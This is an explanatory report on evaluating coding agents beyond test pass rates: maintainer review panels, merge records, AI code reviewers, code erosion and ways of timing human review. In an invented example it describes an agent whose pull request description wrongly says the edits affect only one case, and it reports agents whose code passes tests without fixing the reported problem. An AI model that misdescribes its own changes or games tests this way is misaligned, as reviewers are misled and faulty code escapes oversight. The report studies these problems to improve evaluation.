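# Measuring human review cost and trust calibration for AI-written code

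## What a test pass rate leaves out

A coding agent is an AI system that makes changes to a code repository (a software project's files and their history) with little human direction. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, often a bug report. The agent searches the files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next action, until it submits a change or exhausts its budget. People usually compare agents by their pass rate, the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes a fixed set of automated tests. An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result against the expected one. Pass rates are easy to produce and compare, but they don't measure anything about the people who have to read the code afterwards.

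### From submission to merge

In most serious projects, the author of new code, human or AI, opens a pull request, which is a set of edits submitted for review before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees the removed lines and their replacements, and can comment on a line or suggest an exact edit. On GitHub, a widely used code host, the reviewer then submits one of three decisions, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve and request changes. If the reviewer requests changes, the author revises and the reviewer looks again. Once the reviewer approves, somebody merges the edits into the main code.

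Approval and merging are separate events, and a study that treats one as the other will misjudge some reviewers. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project requires reviews, and that administrators can merge without approval. An author can also keep editing after a reviewer approves, in which case GitHub lets the reviewer withdraw the approval.

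Code review is much older than coding agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) traces it to Fagan's formal inspections of 1976, which were meant to remove defects. Bacchelli and Bird showed in 2013 that the lighter modern form also spreads knowledge of the code through the team and turns up alternative solutions. The studies surveyed in the CodeHealth paper all measure review effort in human units such as attention or time. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to a figure cited in *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that agents should take over the job.

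### How hidden tests become a pass rate

The best-known source of pass rates for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of the report or request and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to catch changes that break something else.

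The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, so 400 solved tasks out of 500 give 80%. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The number of tasks counted also varies slightly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute drops 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. It also deletes the later project history so that a model cannot look up the human fix.

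OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4%. Every frontier model it probed had also reproduced task details or fixes from training data. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Bad tests can make a pass rate too low or too high. In one task that OpenAI describes, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. In SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, some tests are so thin that they let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, for this and other reasons, and withdraws the recommendation. Human engineers identified thin tests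 as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated pipeline did so in 4.1%.

Better tests would fix both errors and are worth having, but they still wouldn't measure anything about the reviewer, because nobody reads the change in this procedure.

### One change that passes every test

In an invented example, a company's billing program crashes whenever a customer record has no postcode. An engineer, Ana, gives the bug report to a coding agent, which opens a pull request that edits nine files. The change fixes the crash and passes both the old tests and a new one for missing postcodes. It would score 1 on a benchmark, the same as a three-line fix.

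Ana's colleague Tom has to review the change. It touches nine files because the agent also rewrote a shared function that tidies up addresses, and Tom spends forty minutes working out which edits matter for the bug. This is active review time, the time a person spends reading, running and commenting on a change. He then spends half an hour removing edits the project does not want. This is rework, the human effort needed to make a submitted change acceptable. A change is acceptable if a competent maintainer of the project would merge it as it stands.

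The request had also sat in Tom's queue overnight. Review latency, the clock time from request to decision, includes that night, although the waiting took none of Tom's attention. The two quantities really do come apart. Among agent-written pull requests on public projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours, while those from Copilot drew the most human reviews, 3.6 each on average. An evaluator who ranked these agents by delay would get a different order from one who ranked them by reviewing. (The ranking is shaky in any case: *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) had review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of those from Codex.)

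The agent interrupted Ana twice before there was anything to review, once for permission to install a package and once to ask whether an invoice with no postcode should show a blank or a dash. Both interruptions took her away from other work. She approved the package without reading the request, but only she could have answered the question about the dash, so that interruption was probably worth having. A SWE-bench run has no such interruptions, because the model gets the report and the repository and has nobody to ask. An agent that guesses correctly scores as well there as one that had good reason to be sure.

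The agent's pull request description wrongly states that the edits affect only invoices with a missing postcode. The rewritten function now returns a blank for any postcode it cannot parse. Until now, a mistyped postcode stopped the invoice with an error and a clerk corrected it. After the merge, the invoice will go out with no postcode, and no test covers that case. Tom reads the description first, checks the missing-postcode branch carefully and skims the rest. Without the description, he might have read more slowly and evenly. An explanation can shorten a review but cause the reviewer to miss a fault, so an evaluator who records only review time will count this one as a success.

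Tom approves the change. It is faulty, meaning that it does not do what it should by the best standard anyone has. Because the fault passed review and reached the main code, it is now an escaped fault. Rejecting a sound change does harm too. Suppose the agent had left the shared function alone and its fix was sound, but Tom, remembering a bad merge from last month, rejected it and spent the afternoon writing his own version. The wasted afternoon would appear in no incident report, because no invoice went wrong and no customer complained.

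The change that scored 1 could still require review time and rework, interrupt the team, misinform them through its explanation, and lead them to wrongly approve or reject it. Reducing one of these problems can worsen another. Tom could have cut his review time to almost nothing by approving the change unread, but that would have raised the risk of a wrong approval.

Differences in review time add up quickly across many changes. If two agents each pass 80 tasks out of 100, but one agent's changes take half an hour longer to review, that agent requires 50 more hours of human time per hundred changes. Outside a benchmark, reviewers also have no hidden tests to show them which changes are bad. If the same 80% pass rate carried over to daily work, they would have to find the 20 bad changes among the 80 good ones themselves. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people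 evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that review is one part of the system. She adds that review capacity was already scarce before agents began to produce changes.

*The End of Code Review* draws the opposite conclusion from the same costs. It argues that human review no longer pays for itself, because agents that scan every file and test leave fewer and fewer defects that only a human would catch, while the human's time costs as much as ever. This may be true for some projects, but checking it requires knowing how many defects reviewers still catch and what each catch costs, neither of which a test pass rate measures.

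### Trust, reliability and reliance

Tom's approval depended on three things that are easy to confuse: the agent's reliability, his trust in its code, and his reliance on it. Reliability is the share of the agent's changes that are sound. Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the code is good. Reliance is behaviour, which here means accepting, checking, repairing or rejecting the code.

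The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude that shapes people's intentions, which they act on only as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who rate their own skill highly and the system's poorly tend to work by hand. Trust and reliance can differ in code review too. A reviewer may approve code they distrust because a release is due, or check every line of code they trust to comply with company policy.

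This makes approval a poor measure of trust, though software researchers often use it as one. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) reviewed how their field uses the word "trust" and found that papers rarely define it. Some researchers, including employees of companies that want more people to use such tools, treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. Baltes and colleagues object that time pressure and the nature of the task also influence acceptance, and that many developers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but still use them. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) find the same confusion in research on AI-assisted decisions generally, where how often a user follows the AI's advice is used to measure both trust and reliance.

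People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse and neglect or underuse disuse, and they traced disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In code review, overreliance means accepting faulty code, and under-reliance means rejecting sound code or rechecking it needlessly. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on human performance, so that people's roles become by-products of the machine. A reviewer who spends the day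 on whatever the agents queued up overnight is arguably in that position.

Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The agent in the earlier example made 80 sound changes in every hundred. A reviewer who accepts everything lets 20 faulty changes through, while one who rejects everything stops all 20 but throws away 80 good ones. Merely persuading the second reviewer to trust the agent more would save some good changes but let more faulty ones through. For Lee and See, appropriate trust is first of all calibrated, meaning that it corresponds to what the system can do. But a reviewer who gives every change an 80% chance of being sound is right on average and still doesn't know which ones to read closely. Lee and See use the word resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A reviewer with good resolution would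 read a corrected typo quickly and a rewritten shared function carefully. Calibration and resolution both have formulas, and both need data on single changes as well as averages.

High trust in a very good agent is also a concern. Lee and See report experiments in which people with other tasks to do failed to notice when highly reliable automation broke down, while people who only had to watch it caught almost every failure. The result held when the researchers used experienced pilots and made the faults infrequent. Code review may differ from these flight simulations, since a reviewer has a definite text to read and can take as long as necessary. Still, it would be rash to assume that reviewers stay as alert when the pass rate rises.

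### The order of work

An evaluator should establish which changes are acceptable before anyone reviews them in a study. Benk and Sokol explain that calibrated trust is a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, so measuring it requires some authority on whether the AI's output was correct. In many real decisions no such authority exists, and they conclude that researchers apply the idea far too widely. Some questions about code are factual, such as whether an invoice prints without crashing. Others, such as whether the project wants its address function rewritten, depend on the maintainers, who may disagree. Tests cannot settle questions of the second kind, which is why METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had maintainers review changes that pass tests.

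Once evaluators know whether each change deserves approval, they can measure the human effort spent on review, rework and interruptions. Effort is hard to interpret without that knowledge. Spending forty minutes to reject a faulty change may be worthwhile, but approving it in two minutes is not a saving. Evaluators can then compare each reviewer's decision with the correct one. Both measurements should account for any explanation that accompanies the change, since it can shorten the review and also bias the decision.

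Results from a controlled study then need to be checked in a working organisation, where reviewers have queues and deadlines and no experimenter is present. This check cannot replace the study, because in daily work nobody knows whether most changes are correct, and some faults surface months later or never. The last step is to combine review time with the number of faults that reviewers miss. This requires putting a price on a fault, and that price differs between a billing program and a hobby project.

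## Deciding which test-passing changes are acceptable

Tom's approval of the billing change counted as a mistake because the change was faulty by assumption. An evaluator has to find out which real changes should be merged, most directly by having a panel of the project's own maintainers review them under controlled conditions.

### A panel of four maintainers

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes for the same pool of tasks, all of which the projects had merged. METR put every change into a private copy of the repository as it stood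 at the time, so the maintainers could work in GitHub as usual. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. Otherwise, a maintainer who dislikes AI-written code could reject it without assessing it. Hiding the author works only partly, as METR acknowledges, because AI-written code has a recognisable style and a maintainer may remember a human fix from years ago. To test whether reviewers can tell, an evaluator can ask them to guess the author after each decision and check whether they do better than chance.

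Each maintainer either approved a change or requested revisions. Those who requested revisions had to give a main reason, which could be that the change failed to fix the reported problem, broke other code, or fell short on quality, for instance by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Recording the reason separates whether a change is sound (it does what it should) from whether it is acceptable, since a sound change can be too clumsily written to accept. The maintainers also scored how close each change was to something they would merge, from 0 to 100%, and recorded their confidence and how long the review took.

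Maintainers saw the same task several times, solved by different models, so they could have become harsher or more lenient with repetition. METR sent out the reviews in waves, with each task appearing at most once per wave, and checked whether approval changed from wave to wave. It rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, which gives no reason to suspect that maintainers' standards shifted.

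### What the maintainers rejected

When METR replaced passing tests with maintainer approval as the criterion for success, the five models' average score fell by 34.9 percentage points. This assumes maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes, and they found a valid fix for only one of the 27 tasks involved. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests far more often, but it looked only at tasks that one of its models kept failing. METR didn't pick its 31 changes at random either, so the assumption may somewhat understate the agents' success.

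The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. They approved hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

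An approval rate doesn't show why reviewers rejected changes. A maintainer can often fix an unconventional variable name in a minute, while a change that misses the point of the bug report may need to be rewritten. Two agents with the same approval rate could therefore leave their reviewers with very different amounts of work, so an evaluator should report those reasons alongside the rate.

### Correcting for maintainers who reject good code

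The panel approved only 68% of the 47 human changes, although their projects had merged all of them. On average, they scored these changes as 90% of the way to something they would merge. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about small remaining fixes.

METR treats 68% as the rate at which this panel approves good changes, and divides the agents' approval rates by it. If the maintainers approve 34% of an agent's changes, the adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. This adjustment shrinks the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer approval rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and got approval on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half of the test-passing changes being unfit to merge.

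Each agent's approval rate is divided by the 68% human baseline, which comes from only 47 changes. The baseline's standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or about 0.068, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Across that interval, the adjusted score of an agent with 34% approval would range from 42% (34 / 81) to 62% (34 / 55), and the average gap for the five models would range from about 16 to 30 points. METR states that its own intervals omit this uncertainty. The average gap stays above zero throughout the range, but a ten-point difference between an agent's adjusted score and a fixed target might not. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many human changes, or nearly 190.

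Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's changes is acceptable, and maintainers approve acceptable changes at rate *s* and unacceptable ones at rate *f*. The share they approve is then

*m* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*, which gives *q* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

METR's correction assumes that *f*, the share of unacceptable changes that maintainers wrongly approve, is zero. If *f* were even 10%, the agent with 34% approval would have a true score of (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, instead of 50%. An evaluator can estimate *f* by slipping changes with known faults into the review queue, which METR did not do.

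The reasons for the 68% figure are also unclear. Some of the rejections may be noise, meaning the same maintainer would have approved the change on another day. Others may reflect standards that have risen since the original merge, or disagreement between colleagues. Showing a maintainer the same change again some weeks later would measure the noise, and showing it to a second maintainer would measure the disagreement. METR divided the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers, so their verdicts cannot be compared case by case. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so differences between projects cannot be separated from differences between maintainers.

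METR cautions that the study does not compare people and agents on equal terms, because each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work in response to reviewers. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automated tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request, although METR told them that the changes had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

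The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Across the five models, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field on release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap between approval and pass rate for current agents will remain unknown until someone repeats the study.

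### How far a rejected change is from acceptable

An approval rate doesn't measure the work needed to fix a rejected change. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, tried to estimate that work. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

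The researchers then inspected 15 of the agent's changes themselves and found none that the projects could merge as is. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. All 15 changes had at least three kinds of problem. Each problem might be easy to fix, but a maintainer needs all of them fixed before merging.

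The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of these changes acceptable, and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. That implies an average of about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed. The changes that passed therefore needed less rework, but 26 minutes was still a third of the time that the original maintainers had spent on the whole task.

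These figures are rough. The researchers estimated repair time by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, without asking the original authors or carrying out any repairs, and the 26-minute figure is based on four changes. The tasks were also much larger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so the maintainers of a small internal tool might have accepted more of the code. A better study would time maintainers making the repairs.

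### Why merge records are a poor substitute

Panels are expensive, and public repositories already contain thousands of agent-written changes that somebody merged or rejected. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tested whether those decisions reflect quality by reading the discussion, test results and later edits for 717 agent-written pull requests. They drew the sample from 9,799 pull requests with some human involvement, all in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars.

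Of the 353 rejected changes, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, because the change was a duplicate, had been superseded, had gone stale, or was only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. An evaluator who counted every rejection as bad code would therefore be wrong in at least three cases out of ten, and would have no visible evidence for that judgment in about three more.

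Conversely, a merge does not show that the agent's original code was acceptable. Reviewers had helped with 15.4% of the 364 merged changes that Peralta and colleagues inspected, asking the agent for revisions in half of those cases and editing the code themselves in the other half. Most of this help concerned missing tests, test configuration or project conventions. The merged code in those cases was presumably acceptable, but the agent's first submission was not. For another 79.1%, the record contains neither a revision nor a reviewer's edit, which could mean that the change was excellent or that nobody read it.

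The mislabelling can change how agents rank. In the full set of 9,799, projects rejected 46% of Devin's changes and 29% of Codex's, so Codex appears much better. But among the rejections that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 24% of Devin's were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. At those rates, about 11% of all Devin's changes and 14% of Codex's were clear failures. If every unexplained rejection were also the agent's fault, the figures would be about 25% and 24%. Either way, most of the 17-point difference disappears, because it came from which projects each agent worked in and how those projects close old requests.

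### Extra tests and AI reviewers

Another way to avoid a panel is to write better tests. SWE-ABS strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified with new ones generated from the official fixes, partly by a language model. The new tests reject about a fifth of the changes from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. These changes are plausible but wrong, which makes them good for evaluating an AI reviewer. Such a reviewer would cost less than a panel if it could do the job.

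Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three models on this task, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each reviewed the same 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models received the bug report and the repository, and could run code and write their own tests. They had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for scoring. By the corrected labels, 55 of the changes were faulty and 35 were sound.

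| Reviewer and effort | Faulty changes accepted (of 55) | Sound changes rejected (of 35) | Faulty changes rejected for the tested fault (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 12 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 22 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 9 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 17 |

Reviewers caught more faults at higher effort, though Opus had made nearly all of its gain by medium effort, when it accepted 26. False alarms were rare almost everywhere, but some of that is less impressive than it looks. A reviewer that approves by default never raises a false alarm, and at low effort Opus accepted 12 of the 35 sound changes without any recorded reasoning.

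The best reviewer, Opus at high effort, has some value as a filter. About 17% of test-passing Django changes are faulty according to the SWE-ABS tests. If Opus screened them, about 9% of the changes it accepted would be faulty. Each review would cost 12 cents.

Using Opus in place of the panel would distort comparisons between agents. At high effort, it accepted 94% of sound changes and 45% of faulty ones. By the formula above, an agent whose changes are 80% sound would get 85% approval, and an agent at 60% would get 75%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to 10. The formula could correct for this if the error rates were the same for every set of changes, but Shen and colleagues found signs that they vary. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the bug report alone, evidently from its training data. At high effort, it accepted 57% of faulty changes where it could reproduce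 the whole fix and 31% where it could reproduce only part. Task difficulty might explain the difference, but it would be unsafe to apply error rates from a famous public project to a company's private code.

A rejection is useful only if the reviewer has found a real fault, so Shen and colleagues also examined the stated reasons. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, 146 of the 205 rejections of faulty changes named the fault that the stronger tests check, 23 named it in part and 36 named something else. Of 290 reviews that accepted a faulty change, 111 described the fault but apparently did not treat it as a reason to reject. Language models classified these reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

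The model may have been right to accept some of these changes. Shen and colleagues had Opus judge whether each bug report requires the behaviour that the stronger test checks. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55 faulty changes and no for 32, with 14 unclear. (The other three fail no test and were relabelled after a reading of the code.) Opus at high effort accepted one of the six clear cases. That is far better than 25 out of 55, but six changes are too few to establish a detection rate, and Opus was judging the requirements while also being one of the models tested. Without the 32 changes that received a "no", the evidence that high effort beats low effort is no longer conclusive for any of the models.

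Extra tests can therefore reject correct fixes, as OpenAI found the original tests did. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews and changed eleven. They changed eight from faulty to sound, mostly because the test required a detail such as a particular helper name or message wording. Anyone who judges changes by strengthened tests should have a person compare each failing test with the bug report before counting the change as faulty.

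Averaging several AI reviews of the same change may well not remove the mistakes either. Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 changes that it reviewed twice, although with so few repeats, up to about 16% of verdicts could still be unstable. The instructions also told the models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, so even a model that followed them perfectly would have missed the quality judgements that account for many of the rejections in METR's study.

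For now, an AI reviewer looks more useful as an assistant to the panel. Of the 232 rejections in the experiment, including false alarms, 216 came with a concrete demonstration, such as an input and the resulting output, which a maintainer could check quickly. A person would still need to read its approvals, or at least a random sample of them. Shen and colleagues did not give the 90 changes to Django maintainers, who might also have missed many of the faults, so the experiment does not show how much better a human panel would be. The first author develops a product that uses AI review, although the results are not favorable to it.

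### Code that is acceptable today and costly to extend

A maintainer who approves a change is also predicting how easily the next person can work with it. Even a careful panel may get this wrong, because any difficulty appears only when somebody adds the next feature.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and ends with Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rework it later. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem.

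The benchmark also measures how the code changes, using two quantities that do not depend on the tests. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it grows with every added branch. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 20 and five 25-line functions with complexity 4. The first has a mass of 200 and the other five have a mass of 20 each, so the program's erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%.

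Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the repositories. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human histories. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. Telling the agents to avoid habits like this made the code cleaner from the start, but it usually still deteriorated. With GPT-5.5, the instruction cut average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

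The comparison with human code needs caution. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' code, but an agent's step was a whole new feature, while a human step was the interval between sampled commits, whatever those contained. The patterns behind the verbosity score also came partly from habits people had noticed in AI-written code. Most importantly, no developer tried to extend any of these programs, so the benchmark shows that the code became more tangled but doesn't measure how many hours that would add to developers' work.

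*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for other developers to maintain. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, other developers were randomly given one of these solutions and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. Developers in the second phase worked about equally fast on both kinds of code, and their finished code did not differ significantly on CodeHealth, a composite quality score. The study found no consistent sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to maintain.

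This is only partly reassuring, because the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in maintenance effort. Its second phase had 75 participants instead of the planned 128. That gave it a 57% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a 17% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. About half of all participants also didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers had to replace many recorded times with participants' own estimates.

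The two studies also looked at different kinds of code. Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly before autonomous coding agents, so a developer had steered the assistant. Every solution had passed acceptance tests and was then extended once. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents extended their own code for three to eight rounds without human intervention. AI-written code could well be easy to extend after one careful round, even if it is not after eight unsupervised ones.

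An experiment that combined the two designs would come closer to what an evaluator needs. Agents would extend a program through several checkpoints, with and without human review in between. Researchers would then time developers new to the code as they added the next feature. By Borg and colleagues' power calculation, comparing two versions of the program would take about 128 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

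## Measuring the time reviewers spend

A panel can establish which changes deserve approval, but it does not measure how much time reviewers spend approving them. The forty minutes that Tom spent on the billing change came from an invented example. In a real project, somebody has to measure review time, and the figures that software teams collect automatically mostly measure something else.

### Five measures of one review

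Suppose a coding agent opens another pull request on a Friday at 17:00. Tom gets to it on Monday morning, leaves two comments, then approves and merges it at 10:00. The review latency is 65 hours, but his active review time is perhaps 22 minutes, so the latency is about 177 times as long as the work.

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers | Friday's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active review time | Minutes people spend reading, running and commenting on the change | How much attention did the review take? | 22 minutes |
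| Review latency | Clock time from the request to the decision | How long did the change wait? | 65 hours |
| Comment count | Written remarks on the change | How much did people write about it? | 2 |
| Review rounds | Passes through review, each ending in a decision or a request for changes | How often did the reviewer have to look again? | 1 |
| Rework time | Minutes people spend making the change acceptable | How much work did the agent leave undone? | 0 minutes |

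Each measure can change without the others changing. Active time is the sum of all reviewers' time, so a second reviewer who also took 22 minutes would have doubled it without necessarily delaying the merge.

The number of review rounds is a less reliable measure of human rework when an agent wrote the code than when a person did. A human author has to go back to work when a reviewer requests changes. A coding agent can make the edits itself, so another round may involve no human rework, but the reviewer still has to read the new version. An agent that needs four rounds can therefore cause little human rework and still take up a lot of active review time.

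The time from submission to integration includes waiting as well as reviewers' effort. The average rose by 49% after companies adopted coding agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, but that figure alone can't distinguish between reviewers working longer on each change and leaving it longer in the queue.

### Self-report and repository records

The simplest way to measure review time is to have reviewers write down how many minutes they spent right after each decision, then add up the numbers. The results depend a good deal on the instructions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial of open-source developers, told participants to count only active time. A developer who waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on the requested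 edits was to report 20 minutes. Participants reported their time before and after the first review separately, which isolates the rework that follows a review.

The trial also compared these self-reported times with the lengths of screen recordings. For the tasks compared, the self-reports implied that AI tools had slowed the developers down by 24%, and the recordings implied 25%. This agreement supports using self-reports to compare two conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the reported minutes are accurate, because the ratio would be the same if every developer had overstated every task by a fifth. An evaluator who wants to know how many hours the work takes still has to check the reported times themselves.

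Self-reports are inaccurate mainly because reviewers round their figures, forget interruptions and answer late. They also get less accurate as the question gets harder. METR (2026), discussing its own survey of AI use, says the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions. Reviewers can answer "How many minutes did you spend on this change?" by recalling something that just happened, but "How much time did the agent save you?" requires them to imagine work that nobody did, and the trial's participants badly misjudged it. Self-reports intrude little on privacy, since reviewers choose what to disclose, but a reviewer whose manager sees the figures has a reason to distort them.

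Repository records take almost as little effort to collect and need nobody's cooperation. A code host stores the time of each request, comment, approval and merge, which is enough to calculate latency, comment count and the number of rounds, but not the minutes a reviewer spent. If Tom opened Friday's change at 9:12 on Monday, commented at 9:30 and 9:50, and approved it at 10:00, the time from his first comment to his approval would be 30 minutes. That span leaves out the 18 minutes before his first comment and includes any time he spent away from the page. If he had approved without comment, the record would hold only one timestamp from him, so there would be no span to calculate. On a public project the privacy burden is small because the records are already public, but inside a company the same timestamps can easily be used to rank employees.

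### Logs and the rule for idle gaps

An editor or browser extension can log when a reviewer opens a file, scrolls, types or runs a command. The log is a list of moments, so the evaluator has to decide which of the gaps between them count as work. A workable starting rule is to count a gap in full if it lasts five minutes or less, and to drop it otherwise. In symbols, with gaps *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on and a threshold *θ*:

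active time = sum of all *gᵢ* for which *gᵢ* ≤ *θ*

Tom's Monday review might produce ten logged events between 9:12 and 10:00, with gaps of 3, 4, 8, 3, 4, 12, 4, 4 and 6 minutes. The five-minute rule counts only the six short gaps, which total 22 minutes. A common variant caps long gaps at the threshold instead of dropping them, assuming the person probably kept working for a while before leaving.

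| Threshold | Long gaps dropped | Long gaps capped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 22 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 36 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |

Estimates of Tom's review time that morning therefore range from 6 to 48 minutes. Which is closest depends on what he was doing during the gaps. If he spent the 8-minute and 6-minute gaps reading a difficult function without touching the mouse, and the 12-minute gap fetching coffee while the tests ran, he reviewed for 36 minutes, and the five-minute rule leaves out more than a third of that time.

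The size of this error depends on the code being reviewed. Reviewers stop to think when code is dense, which leaves longer gaps in the log than when they scroll through sprawling code. Suppose one review has five gaps of 4 minutes and another has three gaps of 7 minutes. With a five-minute threshold, the gaps add 20 minutes to the first review and none to the second. With a ten-minute threshold, they add 20 and 21 minutes, so the second review becomes the longer one. An evaluator comparing an agent that writes long, repetitive changes with one that writes short, intricate ones could therefore get either result by choosing the threshold. The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the comparison, ideally by watching a few dozen reviews and picking the value that comes closest to the observed minutes. If the ranking of two agents changes at thresholds between five and fifteen minutes,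 the log is not enough to rank them.

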